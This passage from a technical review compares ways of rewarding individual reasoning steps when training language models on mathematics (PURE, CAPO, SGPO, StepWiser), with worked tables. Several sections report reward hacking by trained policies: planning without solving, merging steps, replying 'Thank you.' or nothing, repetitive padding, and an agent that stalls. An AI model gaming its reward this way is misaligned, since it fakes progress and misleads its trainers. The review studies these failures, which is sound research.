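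| B | 1, 0, 1 | Right | +0.51 | −0.34 | +0.85 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | +0.51 | −0.34 | −1.18 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | Wrong | −3.55 | −2.37 | −1.18 |

B and C get the same advantages on their first two steps, although only B reaches the right answer. The tie at the second step is more troubling, because B subtracts incorrectly there and C subtracts correctly. Before summing, B's second step had −1.18 and C's had +0.85. But B's next step is correct and C's is wrong, so both sums contain the same two numbers.

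The sum also depends on how many steps a solution has. Suppose C opens with three harmless restatements of the question, and the PRM gives each a 1. Ten of the fifteen verdicts are now 1, and the advantage at C's first step rises from +0.51 to +2.12. A's first step also gets +2.12 in this group, even though A is flawless and C is wrong. GRPO averages over the tokens of each solution, which reduces the effect of padding but doesn't remove it. If all steps are equally long, C's average advantage still rises from −0.34 to +0.35.

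For bad steps, the incentive is reversed. If D put its three wrong steps into one paragraph and the PRM scored them as a single step, its first-step advantage would be −1.53 instead of −3.55. The rule therefore rewards a policy for splitting up steps that the PRM scores highly and merging those it scores poorly. In the ScalePRM experiments, described later, a policy trained with a judge did inflate its steps.

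*DeepSeekMath* tested the rule on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where process supervision did better than outcome supervision on two benchmarks. However, the outcome reward came from a trained reward model, not a direct check of the final answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that a learned score for each step beats a learned score for the whole solution, but not that step scores beat a reliable answer check, which is the comparison most later work makes.

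The team built the PRM's training data the same way Math-Shepherd did, using Monte-Carlo step values. Adding such values counts the same chance of success several times, much as multiplying them does.

Solutions could have at most 1,024 tokens, which left little room for padding and probably limited the damage from it. Retraining the reward model probably helped too. The team tried this using the policy's newer solutions mixed with 10% of the older data, and two rounds improved a 7-billion-parameter policy significantly, with most of the gain in the first round.

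### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

Eleven months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. And a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", while retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training pipeline. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but found their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning small compared with the extra computation.

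The company therefore used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards from two simple checks, one of the final answer and one of the format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This is weaker evidence against PRMs than its many citations suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* discusses PRMs in one paragraph, without figures, after a caveat that the failures don't prove the listed approaches can't produce good reasoning models. The closest thing to supporting data in the paper concerns a different reward, a learned model of human preferences used for general tasks. DeepSeek found that too many training steps with this reward could lead to reward hacking, and limited it to the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

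The paragraph also omits how the failed runs combined their step scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per solution, and later twice as many. If DeepSeek still summed the step scores, the totals could have grown far larger than in solutions of 1,024 tokens.

### Taking the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues start from a mismatch. Researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, but in reinforcement learning the standard return is a sum. PURE uses the lowest score for training as well, so the policy should maximise the expected value of

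min(r₁, …, r_n),

where r₁ to r_n are the step scores of one solution. Let w be the position of the lowest score. The return at step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led up to it. Steps after the worst one get zero, because they can't change the minimum.

In practice, PURE reweights the scores and leaves the summing code alone. Each score becomes

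r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

The weights add up to 1 and favour low scores, and the temperature T controls how strongly they do so. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the other steps' scores drop to zero, so the ordinary sum from step t onward equals G_t. Most of the experiments used T = 0.1.

PURE's PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The table shows the result of each rule for the four solutions, before any comparison with the rest of the group. Its step scores are invented, and wrong steps get negative ones, as in PURE.

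| Solution | Step scores | Return under summing | Return under PURE, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4, 1.5, 0.7 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.47 |
| B | 0.9, −0.7, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.70, −0.70, 0.00 |
| C | 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 | 1.0, 0.1, −0.7 | −0.70, −0.70, −0.70 |
| D | −0.7, −0.8, −0.9 | −2.4, −1.7, −0.9 | −0.86, −0.79, −0.60 |

Padding no longer increases the reward, because another approved step can't raise the minimum. But B and C still tie on their first two steps, now at −0.70, so C's sound set-up is penalized just as it is with an outcome reward. An outcome reward would have given B full credit, but here its third step, which repairs the mistake, gets no reward. Training this way therefore discourages errors but does little to encourage correcting them.

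The returns for A also show that the weighting only approximates the minimum. When the scores are close together, several steps share the weight and the return shrinks toward the end of the solution.

To compute the final advantage, PURE compares each solution with the average of the others in its group and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Cheng and colleagues also ran a GRPO version, which performed similarly, so their findings probably carry over to GRPO.

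### How summing taught a policy to plan without solving

One response from the training data shows the problem with adding step scores. The policy had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote nine steps, and Cheng and colleagues classify the first three as thinking and the other six as the solution. The scores below are derived from the published returns, which use T = 1 and leave out the group comparison.

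| Step | Part | Score | Return under summing | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
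| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the three thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including the fourth, which the PRM scored at 0.90. Stopping after the third step would have given a return of 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. A policy that can't yet solve the problem therefore gets a higher return by stopping before it attempts a solution.

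Cheng and colleagues give an example of the result. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, the policy wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value". Each step described what to do without doing it. Such steps are hard to fault because they contain no arithmetic that could be wrong.

PURE's returns for the rotation problem are negative at every step, with the largest penalty on step 5, the first mistake. Training on this failed attempt therefore no longer makes the thinking steps more likely.

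But the lowest-score rule still rewards stopping early. The lowest score among the three thinking steps is 0.75, while the lowest in the full attempt is −0.70, so a solution that plans and then stops would still score much higher. The policy has to sample such a solution before the rule can reinforce it, whereas with sums, every failed attempt that begins with a good plan pushes the policy toward one. This suggests that the lowest-score rule should delay the failure rather than prevent it.

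### The three reward settings

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, the set of human step labels. It scores 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the earlier PRM trained on the same labels, so the failures below aren't due to an unusually poor scorer. The labels may be part of the problem, since *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of them are wrong.

The policies were three Qwen2.5 models, trained on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems with eight solutions per problem. The first setting used only the PRM as the reward, and the second used only a check of the final answer. The third used the PRM on every problem and added the answer check on a random tenth of them. The table gives the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with the lowest-score rule applied in the two settings that used the PRM.

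| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Outcome reward only | PRM and 10% outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Policies trained with the PRM alone did about as well as those trained with the outcome reward, without using reference answers. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems, the runs that used the PRM needed about 30% of the training steps to reach the outcome-only run's accuracy. This comparison leaves out the extra compute needed at each step to run a 7-billion-parameter scorer over all the solutions.

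The PRM also had an advantage because its labels and the policies' training problems both came from MATH. In *The Imitation Game*, a PRM trained on the same labels did much worse than an outcome reward on story problems.

The best-known result is the average score of 53.3, which is 5.0 points above the outcome reward alone. Almost all of that gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5% (nine more problems solved). The average gain on the other four benchmarks is about 0.6 points. The other two policies gained less, 3.8 and 2.7 points, but their gains are spread more evenly over the benchmarks and are better evidence that the mixture helps.

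All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes runs that later broke down look better than they were. The run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only the PRM broke down at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

With summing, training collapsed much sooner, at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. A run that added the answer check on a tenth of the problems also collapsed at step 25. With the lowest-score rule, training with the same mixture was about as stable as with the outcome reward alone.

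### Failures that survive the lowest-score rule

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. Planning without solving is the first, and they blame it on summing.

In the second, the policy writes its whole solution as a single step. The PRM treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it had to find a median in an isosceles triangle. It placed the triangle wrongly on a grid and got √545 instead of 30. The whole solution was one block of text, so it received only one score.

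The cause was an early version of the group comparison, which subtracted the other solutions' average score per step once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each total 0.6, a one-step solution is left with 0.5, while a six-step solution is left with 0 at its first step. PURE now spreads the subtraction over tokens. The failure depends on the subtracted average (the baseline), regardless of whether step scores are summed or the lowest is taken.

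In the third kind, the policy answers a mathematics problem with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if it is the entire response. This was the most common failure under the lowest-score rule, and runs that used only the PRM eventually ended in it. The rule may favour it, because a response with one harmless step has no second step to lower the minimum. The remedy was the answer check, which gives such a response no reward.

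A fourth breakdown occurred with the answer check in place, in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B where Cheng and colleagues had doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. Up to step 360, none of the solutions with right answers were highly repetitive. At step 361, some long, repetitive solutions passed the answer check, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Giving such solutions no reward hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

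There is good evidence that summing step scores is the main cause of the early collapse. With the same PRM and training problems, switching from the sum to the lowest score moved the breakdown from step 25 to step 270. But the lowest-score rule changes two things at once. It directs the penalty to the worst step, and it keeps returns within the range of a single score, however long the solution is. Averaging the step scores would also keep returns in that range, so a run with averages could show which change matters.

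A test of the temperature hints that the exact minimum isn't essential. Qwen2.5-7B, trained for 230 steps with the mixed reward, reached an average of 45.6 with T = 0.1 but only 42.8 with T = 0.01, which is closest to a true minimum. The much softer T = 1 also gave 42.8. (The figures for T = 0.1 are identical on all five benchmarks to those in the main results for the PRM alone, so one of the two sets may have the wrong label.)

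Pan and colleagues describe two other methods, both from 2024, that limit how much reward a policy can gain from extra steps. Clip caps each step's reward at a threshold, and Delta bounds the change in reward between neighbouring steps.

Pan and colleagues also write that PURE "solves" the problem of good steps masking bad ones. That fairly describes the formula, since one bad step now sets the value of the whole solution. But "solves" is too strong if it extends to reward hacking, which Cheng and colleagues themselves call inevitable when a PRM is the only reward.

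Later work suggests that the PRM itself is a separate cause of reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues reused the lowest-score rule with two PRMs trained on the same solutions, one with ground-truth labels and one without any labels. Policies rapidly hacked the PRM trained with ground-truth labels, but hacked the other less often and usually less severely. Since the rule was the same, the difference must come from the PRMs.

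Something like planning without solving also occurred outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with GRPO on an outcome reward plus a judge's process reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before delivering a result. 44.1% of its runs ended in truncation, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. Adding an outcome reward therefore doesn't always prevent this failure, and the balance between the two rewards also matters.

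### The step rewards already inside plain GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that the outcome reward in GRPO carries some information about individual steps, although PURE's comparison treats it as carrying none. When several solutions in a group begin with exactly the same tokens, their updates on those tokens add up to the same total as if GRPO had given the shared opening its own step reward, equal to the average outcome reward of the solutions that contain it. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value, based on the few solutions in the group that continue from it.

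In the four-solution example, A, B and C all reach 102 in their first step, and two of the three end with the right answer, so the implicit reward for reaching 102 is 2/3. The group's mean is ½ and its standard deviation is ½, so the step's advantage is +0.33 in each of the three solutions, or +1 in total. The total is the same in plain GRPO, where the three advantages are +1, +1 and −1.

The same calculation for the second step gives the net effect described in the first section, which favours B's false "98". The implicit rewards are real step rewards, but they measure success rather than correctness, and they are very noisy with so few continuations.

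The proof assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group, rather than within each solution first, and that each batch gets only one update. Many current implementations average the loss this way. *Rewarding Progress* found that outcome rewards already credit useful steps on average over many samples. Sullivan and Koller extend this by showing that it holds exactly within a single group, provided the solutions overlap.

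Nearly every group has a shared opening. In a run with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had none, and in a run with groups of 36, all 1,100 had one. This condition is easy to meet, since one shared word is enough, but the overlap grew considerably during training.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that the need to adapt GRPO to explicit step rewards is questionable. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it redescribes the usual update without adding information to it. If every answer in a group is wrong, the implicit rewards are all equal, but an external PRM can still score the solutions differently.

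The theorem exposed a flaw in GRPO. A shared opening counts once for every solution that contains it, so common openings dominate the update. In one of the paper's examples, six solutions have an average reward of 0.42. Three share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. Because this is below the group average, the opening gets a negative advantage, which the update applies three times, even though the best solution in the group begins that way. The paper proposes λ-GRPO, which divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share the text up to that point.

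Sullivan and Koller compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, each with and without the KL penalty. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 55.8% for Qwen without the penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with it. For Llama, it rose from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty and fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with it. The largest gain is partly due to a poor baseline, because plain GRPO without the penalty lowered Qwen's accuracy from 51.8% before training to 48.4%. All the runs used one training set, and the margin of error on AIME, the smallest benchmark, is about nine points for Qwen.

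## CAPO: penalising the steps a judge marks wrong

DeepSeekMath and PURE needed a trained PRM, and both gave Solution B's wrong subtraction the same advantage as Solution C's correct one. *CAPO* (credit assignment policy optimization; Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the PRM with a general-purpose language model not trained for the job. This judge reads a finished solution and lists the wrong steps, and every token in those steps loses a fixed amount of reward.

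### From a list of wrong steps to advantages

The judge receives the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, which is split into numbered steps at line breaks. It first decides whether the policy's solution is correct and, if it isn't, lists the numbers of the wrong steps. A single run of the judge covers the whole solution. The judge is also prompted to check each step independently, so a step doesn't count as wrong just because it uses an earlier wrong result. Under that instruction, Solution D's verdicts would be 0, 1, 1 instead of 0, 0, 0.

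Critiques of the same solution vary, so Xie and colleagues usually sampled four per solution and combined them by vote. The intersection rule marks a step wrong only if every critique lists it, the majority rule if at least half do, and the union rule if any does. Suppose a single critique lists a wrong step 70% of the time and a correct step 10% of the time, and critiques err independently.

| Rule | Wrong steps marked | Correct steps marked |
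|---|---|---|
| One critique | 70% | 10% |
| Intersection of four | 24% | 0.01% |
| Majority of four | 92% | 5% |
| Union of four | 99% | 34% |

Four critiques from the same model will often share a mistake, so real voting helps less than this.

The reward of a token is then

R = 2a − Pe,

where a is 1 if the final answer is right, e is 1 if the token lies in a step that the vote marked wrong, and P is the step penalty, normally 1. A program checks the final answer, so the judge affects only the second term. A token can earn 2, 1, 0 or −1. To get advantages, CAPO subtracts the mean reward of all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

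With the original verdicts for the four solutions, and steps of equal length, the mean is 0.58 and the standard deviation 1.32.

| Solution | Token rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | +1.07, +1.07, +1.07 |
| B | 2, 1, 2 | +1.07, +0.32, +1.07 |
| C | 0, 0, −1 | −0.44, −0.44, −1.20 |
| D | −1, −1, −1 | −1.20, −1.20, −1.20 |

CAPO distinguishes B's wrong subtraction from C's correct one but ranks the wrong one higher. Training still reinforces "102 − 2 = 98" and suppresses C's two good steps, though less strongly than plain GRPO, which would give the wrong subtraction +1 and C's good steps −1.

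The group as a whole looks slightly better. Under CAPO, the correct subtraction after "17 × 6 = 102" earns 2 in A and 0 in C. Its average of 1 equals what the wrong subtraction earns in B, so CAPO favours neither, whereas plain GRPO favours the wrong one.

### Why the answer comes first

These results occur because the penalty is smaller than the reward for a right answer, so every token in a right solution gets a higher reward than any token in a wrong one, whichever steps the judge marks wrong. A larger penalty would correct the advantages of B and C, and Xie and colleagues tested several penalty sizes on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table below shows the calculated advantages for the four solutions and the average accuracy across MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC23.

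| Step penalty P | B's wrong step | C's correct steps | Average accuracy | MATH-500 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.92 | −0.93 | 29.3 | 47.8 |
| 1 | +0.32 | −0.44 | 30.2 | 47.6 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 29.5 | 51.1 |
| 5 | −0.62 | +0.35 | 26.2 | 46.8 |

Only the penalty of 5 pushes both B's mistake down and C's good steps up, but it produced the worst policy. That policy scored 26.2, below the 29.9 the same model scored before any reinforcement learning. During training, its solutions got longer and the reward per token rose. Xie and colleagues observed that an excessive penalty teaches the policy to write long, simple, correct steps while its final answers get worse.

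This may be because the policy can gain without solving the problem once a correct step in a wrong solution earns a positive advantage, and the steps least likely to be marked wrong are those that attempt the least. PURE's policy similarly learned to plan without solving. CAPO doesn't add up step scores, which would make this failure worse, but a reward that gives correct steps enough weight can cause it without summing.

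With a penalty of 2, a wrong step in a right solution and a correct step in a wrong solution both earn 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. Yet this penalty did best on MATH-500, by 3.3 points, and a penalty of 1 leads overall only because of the other two tests. The experiment is good evidence against a penalty of 5, but weak evidence that 1 is better than 2.

How CAPO treats a step also depends on the rest of the group. If the group contained only A and B, both right, B's wrong step would get −2.24 and every other step +0.45. If it contained only C and D, both wrong, C's correct steps would get +1.41 and all the wrong steps −0.71. So with P = 1, training gives the desired credit when the answers are all right or all wrong, and the compromise arises only in mixed groups. This fits Xie and colleagues' remark that step feedback matters most late in training, when many solutions have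 the same outcome. But the incentive to write easy, correct steps remains in groups with no right answer.

The published prompt may weaken the late benefit, because the judge is told to list wrong steps only if it considers the solution incorrect. B's answer matches the reference, so a judge could declare B correct and list no wrong steps. The wrong subtraction would then receive the full 2 instead of the lower value that the reward formula assigns to a wrong step in a right solution.

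Suppressing the good steps in C may also do harm. *Save the Good Prefix* examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. On eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. That comparison favours the openings, because each one got 32 continuations, so a problem could get many more attempts than in the first round.

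*Save the Good Prefix* gives the correct opening of a wrong solution a reward α between 0 and 1, then subtracts the group's average. With α = ½, C's first two steps would still get an advantage of −0.08. For more capable models, the method therefore raises negative advantages on such steps to zero, so the steps are neither penalised nor reinforced. In mixed groups, this is a gentler way to help C than a large penalty.

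### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues trained four policies. They first trained the two Qwen2.5 models on 860,000 written solutions, while the two Llama models were already instruction-tuned. Reinforcement learning used 16 solutions per problem. The smaller model of each family trained on problems from MATH, and the larger on problems from the harder DAPO-Math. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for the Qwen policies and Llama-3-70B-Instruct for the Llama policies.

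The table gives mean accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for the two larger policies and on three for the smaller ones. "Fine-tuned" means trained only on written solutions.

| Policy | Fine-tuned | GRPO, answer check | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, intersection | CAPO, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
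| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

The clearest gain is on Qwen2.5-7B, where CAPO with majority voting scored 34.8 and GRPO scored 31.2. Half of that gain comes from AIME24, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, and AIME24 has only 30 problems. But CAPO also gained 3.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on OlympiadBench, which are much larger tests, so the improvement isn't just luck on a few problems. It didn't extend to general reasoning, where CAPO with majority voting averaged 40.8 over three benchmarks and GRPO averaged 41.0.

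The evidence from the other policies is weaker. Llama-3-3B did worse with one-critique CAPO than with plain GRPO. Its best result, 23.7, depends on an increase from 16.9% to 26.8% on AMC23, while its score fell on AIME24 and stayed level on MATH-500. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one-critique CAPO only matched the fine-tuned model.

A larger concern is that the GRPO baseline was weak. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO scored 31.2 and fine-tuning alone scored 31.3, so GRPO did not improve on fine-tuning. The learning rate for this model was very low, at 2 × 10⁻⁸, and GRPO may have barely changed the policy as a result. CAPO used the same learning rate but had more groups to learn from, because it can compare steps even when every answer is wrong, as often happens on DAPO-Math. This is a real advantage of the method, but a better-tuned GRPO run might have narrowed the gap.

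Xie and colleagues call the gains statistically significant because accuracy varied little over three runs. For the majority vote on Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation was 0.0 on three of the four mathematics benchmarks. Separately trained policies would be unlikely to match so closely, so the runs were probably repeated tests of one policy. Repeated tests give little information about how much accuracy would change if the policy were trained again.

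### How much depends on the judge

The judge was about ten times the size of the largest policy and seventy times the size of the smallest. Xie and colleagues compare the judge and policy to a teacher and student, and consider the difference in ability a reason to trust the judge's verdicts. That difference also makes the gain harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the judge's knowledge rather than better credit assignment.

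One of their baselines partly addresses this by combining the answer check with the same kind of judge's assessment of the whole solution. It scored 31.1 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than the answer check alone, so adding a large judge isn't enough to improve the score. But a list of wrong steps conveys much more of the judge's knowledge than a verdict on the whole solution, which adds little when a program already checks the answer. A stricter control would fine-tune the policy on solutions the judge writes.

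Removing the reference solution made little difference. Without it, CAPO with the intersection rule averaged 32.4 in mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 33.1 with it, and the difference over all seven benchmarks was only 0.1 points. The main table gives a mathematics average of 33.7, rather than 33.1, for nominally the same method. It also gives an AIME24 accuracy of 7.1% rather than 4.2%, which shows how unstable results are on AIME24, the smallest benchmark.

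CAPO relies on a general model's ability to find errors, but on ProcessBench the judge for the Qwen policies correctly located the first error in fewer than half of the flawed solutions. The judge had no reference solution in that test, but an example printed with CAPO's prompt shows how a judge can go wrong even with one. The policy had to find the constant v in a quadratic equation with a known root, and the correct value is 7. In step 3, the policy changed a plus sign to a minus sign. The judge instead marked step 5 as wrong, although it follows correctly from step 3. It also listed later steps because the error "propagates", despite being told not to in the prompt. Its own corrected calculation kept the wrong sign and did not reach 7. CAPO's formula would therefore penalise sound steps and leave the mistake in step 3 unpunished.

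Xie and colleagues describe the step rewards as reliable and deterministic, but they don't report how often the judge's verdicts are right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats judges' scores as proxies until someone calibrates them against what happens when a step changes or the policy continues from it. Even a correct list of wrong steps would not show which of them made the final answer wrong.

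Combining several critiques by vote, which could help with unreliable verdicts, had a small and inconsistent effect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 in mathematics with one critique, 34.8 with the majority vote and 35.0 with the union, although the union is the rule most likely to penalise correct steps. The two smallest policies did best with the intersection rule. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the rule's strictness, saying that every critique must agree before a step earns a positive reward. In the formula, however, every critique must agree before a step is penalised, which makes intersection the most lenient of the rules.

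The same point applies to the test of two, four and eight critiques, which used the intersection rule on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average score on general reasoning rose from 33.2 with two critiques to 34.1 with four and 35.0 with eight, and mathematics scores were also highest with eight. Xie and colleagues attribute the trend to consensus averaging out noise. But each extra critique can only remove steps from the intersection. With the 70% detection rate assumed earlier, two critiques would agree on 49% of wrong steps and eight on only 6%. The improvement may therefore come from fewer penalties, which bring the reward closer to a plain outcome reward. Repeating the test with a majority vote, or with a judge better trained for the task, would show which explanation is right.

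### A judge only for groups that always fail

In groups with both right and wrong answers, the judge's verdicts compete with the signal from the answer check. Groups with only wrong answers don't have this conflict, and they are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that with 16 solutions per problem, every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end.

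Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a judge only for these groups. Their method, SGPO, gives the judge a reference solution and asks for the first error. If s is the share of steps before that error, the wrong solution earns

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − γ))).

With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, a solution that fails at the first step gets a reward of 0.01, one that is correct for a third of its steps gets 0.16, and one that is correct for two-thirds gets 0.84. The paper gives the two values in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would put every reward near 0.01. The rewards then go through the ordinary GRPO formula.

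Unlike CAPO, SGPO gives each response a single reward. In a group of only C and D, C earns 0.84 and D 0.01, so every token of C gets +1 and every token of D gets −1. Training would therefore reinforce C's mistake, "half of 100 is 40", along with its good set-up. *Save the Good Prefix* criticises SGPO for this. SGPO still learns nothing from a group whose solutions all fail after the same share of steps, though Chen and colleagues rarely saw this happen.

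Partial credit provably speeds up learning in a toy problem with two steps, each of which the policy initially gets right half the time. GRPO credits a good first step only when the second also succeeds, whereas SGPO credits it either way, so the policy learns the first step faster and the second more slowly than under GRPO. After one update, the chance of getting both steps right rises from 25% to 29.0% with SGPO and 28.2% with GRPO, and SGPO stays ahead at every later update. The proof assumes a judge that never makes a mistake.

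In the most direct test, policies were trained only on groups where every answer was wrong. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gained 1.1 points and the 32-billion-parameter version gained 2.1, compared with 0.7 and 1.5 after training only on correct solutions. The order reversed on the training problems, where the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 31.7% to 38.7% after training on correct solutions but fell to 30.1% after training on wrong ones. Partial credit seems to have improved its general reasoning without helping it solve the problems it had failed.

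In ordinary GRPO training, SGPO used the judge only in the first three of 12 passes through the data. Chen and colleagues estimate that this adds at most 2.5% to training time. The table gives the average over nine mathematics benchmarks. For the first policy, which had four judges, it shows the best result.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | SGPO | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
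| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 | Claude 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 | o4-mini |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 | o4-mini |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 | DeepSeek-V3 |

The gains are small, but they appear for every policy, which makes them more convincing than any single result. They are less consistent across benchmarks, and SGPO did worse than GRPO on some of them. With QwQ-32B as the judge for the 7-billion-parameter policy, four runs averaged 64.6 with one critique and 65.2 with a majority vote. Voting also halved the spread between runs, which is better evidence for voting than CAPO provides.

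Given 16 attempts per problem on five of the benchmarks, the policy trained with SGPO also solved ten problems that the policy trained with GRPO never solved, and missed only one that the GRPO policy solved.

Chen and colleagues report that the method works best when failed solutions are mostly sound, and less well when they go wrong at the start. Many of the mostly sound failures reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before giving an answer. If the judge finds no error in such a solution, it receives almost the same reward as a correct one, so training may reinforce reasoning that never finishes. The answer check can't correct this, because no solution in the group has a right answer. Using the judge only in the first quarter of training limits this risk, but failures after that point then provide no training signal.

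## StepWiser and other judges trained for the task

CAPO and SGPO prompted general-purpose models to act as judges, without training them for the task. A judge can also be trained with reinforcement learning. It writes out its reasoning about a step, gives a verdict, and is rewarded when the verdict is right. Checking the verdict requires a label for the step, and human step labels are scarce. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Meta, made labels from sampled continuations instead.

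### Dividing the reasoning into chunks

Xiong and colleagues first replaced steps split at blank lines with larger ones, called chunks. Splitting at blank lines often separates an introductory phrase from its equation, which leaves the judge with fragments that contain little to check. A chunk must serve one purpose and follow one line of reasoning, and it ends when the solution moves to a new phase, such as from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

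The policy learns to mark the chunks itself. The team sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and kept up to four with correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B divided these into chunks, and the team discarded any division that altered the text. The team then fine-tuned two policies on the remaining divided solutions, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, but the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller policy and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one.

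Splitting solutions into fewer steps reduces the number of labels needed, but labelling for the larger policy still took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs. Labelling would take far more computing for reasoning models, whose solutions often have over 150 steps when split at blank lines. Xiong and colleagues didn't have the computing resources to try these models.

### Three rules for labelling a chunk

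The labels come from Monte-Carlo step values, each estimated from 16 continuations sampled from the policy. Let q be the value after the chunk and q₀ the value before it. Xiong and colleagues compared three rules for labeling a chunk good or bad from these values.

Under the absolute rule, a chunk counts as good if q > 0, so one successful continuation is enough. The rule doesn't measure whether the chunk helped or hurt.

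The second rule adds progress to the value, as *Rewarding Progress* proposed. A chunk is good if

q + α(p − p₀) > 0, where p = 1 − (1 − q)⁴.

Here p is the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds, and p₀ is the same chance before the chunk. The ratio rule calls a chunk good if

q / q₀ > γ.

For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the team set α to 0.8 and γ to 0.7. The table applies these settings to four invented chunks.

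| Successes before | Successes after | Absolute | Value plus progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | Good | Good (+0.75) | Good (0.86) |
| 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | Good | Good (+0.05) | Bad (0.50) |
| 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 | Good | Bad (−0.29) | Bad (0.25) |
| 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Bad | Bad (−0.33) | Bad (0.00) |

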